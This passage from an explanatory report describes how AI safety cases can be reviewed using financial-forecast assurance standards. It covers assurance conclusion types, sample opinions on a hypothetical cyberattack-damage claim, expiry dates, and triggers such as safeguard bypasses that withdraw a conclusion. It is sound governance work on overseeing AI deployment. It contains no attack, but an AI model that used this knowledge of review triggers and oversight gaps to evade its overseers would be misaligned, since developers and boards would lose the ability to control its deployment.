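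The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the argument's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code. Neither incident involved any skill at avoiding detection. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage is enough to challenge the premise.

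The reviewers rated the test results as moderate support for narrow claims about how the model behaved on those tasks and weak support for the broader claims about deployment. They considered giving numerical likelihoods but decided these would be too subjective, especially because the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who tried weighing the evidence this way found that it made them think more carefully, though the results weren't directly useful. That is a good reason to use numerical confidence to find weak points in a case but to be wary of stating it in the conclusion.

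For other reviewers, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues recommend:

- getting a written statement of the decision that the safety case supports, the property it claims, and how long it stays valid;
- working out the routes to harm, the remaining risk and the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's own analysis;
- obtaining the hazard analysis and models of the system and its surroundings, under controlled access if they are confidential;
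- writing counter-cases and giving the developer a chance to answer them.

They add that a review with close contact could have been faster, since the reviewers could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. This is a strong reason for practitioners to check scope in the first week.

The review is limited evidence for the method. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, helped create Assurance 2.0, and nobody compared the findings with those of a team using another method. The reviewers also applied the standards for a deployment decision to a document that may never have been used to make one. They praise the safety case as unusually explicit and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. Still, the reviewers were a small team with almost no inside access, and they found problems that affect what the safety case can support.

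They name METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the closest related work, and say one difference is their own limited contact with the developer. A practitioner examining a forecast needs closer contact to see results from unreleased models.

### The objection from safety engineers

The assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize most AI safety cases for arguing mainly that a finished model is safe to release because tests haven't found a problem. In aviation, they write, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one step in showing this. They think a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of service.

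They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. One sign is a claim with evidence but no argument connecting the two. They found this in a published template, where the claim was that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

A developer that predicts how capable its next model will be also decides how to train it. If the forecast shows a dangerous ability arriving in June, the developer could change the training data or postpone the run. A safety case that presents the June date as something the developer cannot influence leaves out the developer's most direct means of control. The practitioner should ask which development decisions the forecast influenced, and be suspicious if there were none.

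The comparison with aviation is limited because aircraft engineers understand how their designs work, while, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Good decisions during training are therefore weaker evidence of safety than good decisions in designing a wing, and AI developers will have to rely more on tests after training.

Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should adapt to its setting. An assurance engagement needs fixed criteria, but these can specify how the developer must support and update its argument without prescribing the argument.

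### Choosing the conclusion

The PCAOB's AT 301 has the most detailed rules on what to conclude about a forecast, and a practitioner can borrow them for a safety case.

| Conclusion | When AT 301 calls for it | Example for the $50 million claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified** | The assumptions provide a reasonable basis and the presentation follows the guidelines | Good evidence supports all four factors |
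| **Qualified ("except for")** | The presentation has a fault that doesn't hide a significant assumption | The developer doesn't explain how it converted foreign losses into dollars |
| **Adverse** | A significant assumption lacks a reasonable basis, or the developer hasn't disclosed it | Police records contradict the number of groups |
| **Disclaimer** | The practitioner couldn't carry out a necessary procedure | Another company refuses to release the data behind the success rate |

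In AT 301's example of an adverse opinion, a company's sales forecast assumes that its defence contracts will continue. The contracts are about to expire, no new ones are under negotiation, and the government has already hired another supplier. In its example of a disclaimer, 23% of the forecast income comes from a business that has made no forecast of its own, so the practitioner can't find support for that part of the income.

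Under AT 301, a practitioner can't write "except for the number of groups, the assumptions are reasonable". The standard bars such exceptions, whether for an unreasonable assumption or a limit on the practitioner's work, because readers would find them hard to interpret. The assumptions in a forecast depend on each other. If the number of groups is wrong, the success rate may be wrong for the same reason, and a reader can't tell how far off the $40 million estimate is. The exception would also leave the board not knowing whether the number of groups is right, which it needs to know because 17% more groups would make the claim false.

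A developer will probably prefer a disclaimer to an adverse conclusion because it sounds neutral. The practitioner should give an adverse conclusion if the developer could have supported an important assumption but didn't, and a disclaimer if something stopped the practitioner from finding out. Both should have the same effect on a release decision, since a safety case has to show that the system is safe, and either way it hasn't.

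Under the IAASB's guidance, a practitioner can add several kinds of paragraph to the conclusion. One describes inherent limitations, which exist whether or not the developer mentions them. For example, nobody can measure the uplift directly. An emphasis of matter paragraph draws attention to something the developer has already disclosed that is fundamental to understanding the claim, such as a note that the claim fails if all four factors are 4% too low. A paragraph on other matters covers relevant information missing from the developer's document, such as the fact that a different firm examined last year's forecast.

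An emphasis of matter or other-matter paragraph can't replace a modified conclusion. A practitioner who thinks the number of groups has no basis can't sign an unmodified conclusion and mention the problem in one of these paragraphs. Recommendations can also confuse readers, who may take them for hidden qualifications.

The wording also has to make the level of assurance clear. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can't describe the assurance as "moderate" or "high", or write that the work was "based on" the standard. A limited assurance conclusion is worded negatively ("nothing has come to our attention"), which many readers find difficult. The IAASB suggests explaining that there may still have been something to find. A report that gives reasonable assurance on some parts and limited assurance on others should identify the level for each part.

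### Three conclusions for the $50 million claim

Suppose the developer has narrowed its claim to the first three months of 2027. It projects that AI will add to the expected damage from one kind of cyberattack at a rate of less than $50 million a year. It has labelled two assumptions hypothetical: that defenders won't improve their defences in response to AI, and that police won't shut down any active group. Both raise the projected damage, so neither makes AI look safer than it is. The developer's assumption about how well the safeguards work is a best estimate, which it has to support. The reports are only for the board, because a projection isn't suitable for general use.

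The first version assumes that new trials and records now support all the important estimates and that the average simulated result is below the limit.

> **Supported.** The projection depends on two hypothetical assumptions: defenders will not improve their defences in response to AI, and police will not shut down any active group. In our opinion, the developer calculated the projection correctly from its assumptions (reasonable assurance). Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the other assumptions, listed in Annex A, fail to provide a reasonable basis for the projection, given the two hypothetical ones (limited assurance). We did less work on the assumptions than on the calculation and may have missed errors. We give no assurance about the damage that will occur, which may be far above or below the projection. This conclusion expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier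 if an event in Annex C occurs.

In the second version, the practitioner has found evidence against one of the estimates.

> **Unsupported.** The projection depends on two hypothetical assumptions: defenders will not improve their defences in response to AI, and police will not shut down any active group. It also assumes that 260 groups will attack, a figure supplied by the developer's staff. Police records already show 310 active groups, and the claim fails if 303 attack. In our opinion, the assumptions do not provide a reasonable basis for the projection, and the safety case should not rely on it. We have not concluded that the damage will exceed the limit, and we give no assurance about the outcome.

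In the third, the practitioner couldn't examine the evidence.

> We rate this projection **not assessable**. It assumes, hypothetically, that defenders will not improve their defences in response to AI and that police will not shut down any active group. It also assumes that 3% of attacks will succeed, a figure taken from another company's tests. That company did not let us see its records, and the estimates of damage depend on the same tests. We could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion on the projection or its assumptions, so we express none. We give no assurance about the outcome. The board should treat the claim as unexamined.

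A complete report would also identify the criteria, the standard, the work done and each party's responsibilities. If the developer gives a range instead of a limit, AT 301 requires another paragraph explaining that the result may fall outside that range.

### When the conclusion expires

AT 301 reports end with the practitioner disclaiming responsibility for updating them. That may be reasonable for a company's profit forecast, but it is dangerous in an AI safety case, because people may keep citing a report after the model has changed. The IAASB's guidance suggests checking that the developer dates its forecast and confirms that the assumptions were appropriate on that date. A safety case also needs a date after which nobody may rely on it.

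The practitioner can work out that date from the assumption likely to stop holding first. Suppose attackers succeed 3% of the time on 1 January, and better tools might double this rate within a year. The rate would reach the break-even value of 3.5% after 81 days, on 23 March. It would average about 3.3% over the first three months, so the claim could still hold for that period, but the average over the full year would be about 4.3%, and the claim would fail.

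Some events should end the conclusion before its date. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues criticise the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card for assuming that if one model stays below an alert threshold, so will any model developed before the next scheduled test. Meanwhile, the developer is working to improve many of the abilities in question because they make the product more useful. They recommend that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. For the $50 million claim, Annex C might contain:

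| Event | Trigger | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|
| **New model** | The developer changes its model or tools, or any company releases a model with a higher score on a named hacking benchmark | The developer for its own changes, the practitioner for other companies' releases |
| **Crossed benchmark** | Any model, released or not, solves half the tasks in that benchmark's hardest set | The developer's testing team, or the practitioner if the result is public |
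| **Incident** | At least 20 of the first 400 recorded attacks succeed, or one attack causes more than $100 million in damage | The developer's incident team |
| **Failed safeguard** | Somebody finds a way past the safeguards that works for most users | The head of security |

The list includes other companies' models because the claim is about the damage from AI in general. Those companies' releases would matter less if the claim covered only the developer's own model.

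The incident trigger will reliably catch only large errors. If the true success rate is 3%, it goes off by chance about 2% of the time. At 3.5%, where the claim already fails, it goes off only about 7% of the time, compared with about 80% at a rate of 6%. A lower trigger would catch more of the small errors but cause more false alarms. The board should choose the level beforehand, because once 19 attacks have succeeded, everyone involved will have a reason to dispute the twentieth.

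The developer and the practitioner should agree in the engagement letter on what happens after a trigger. For example, whoever sees the trigger tells the practitioner and a named board member within two working days. The practitioner then withdraws the conclusion and notifies everyone who received the report. Within a week, the board decides whether to restrict access, switch off the model or accept the risk while the developer prepares a new forecast, and records its reasons. If the board doesn't decide in time, the developer should restrict access automatically.

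None of this works for a downloadable model, because the developer can't recall it. The claim for such a model has to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use it, including later improvements to the tools around it. If the evidence covers only the first three months, the practitioner can't give a supported conclusion for that release.
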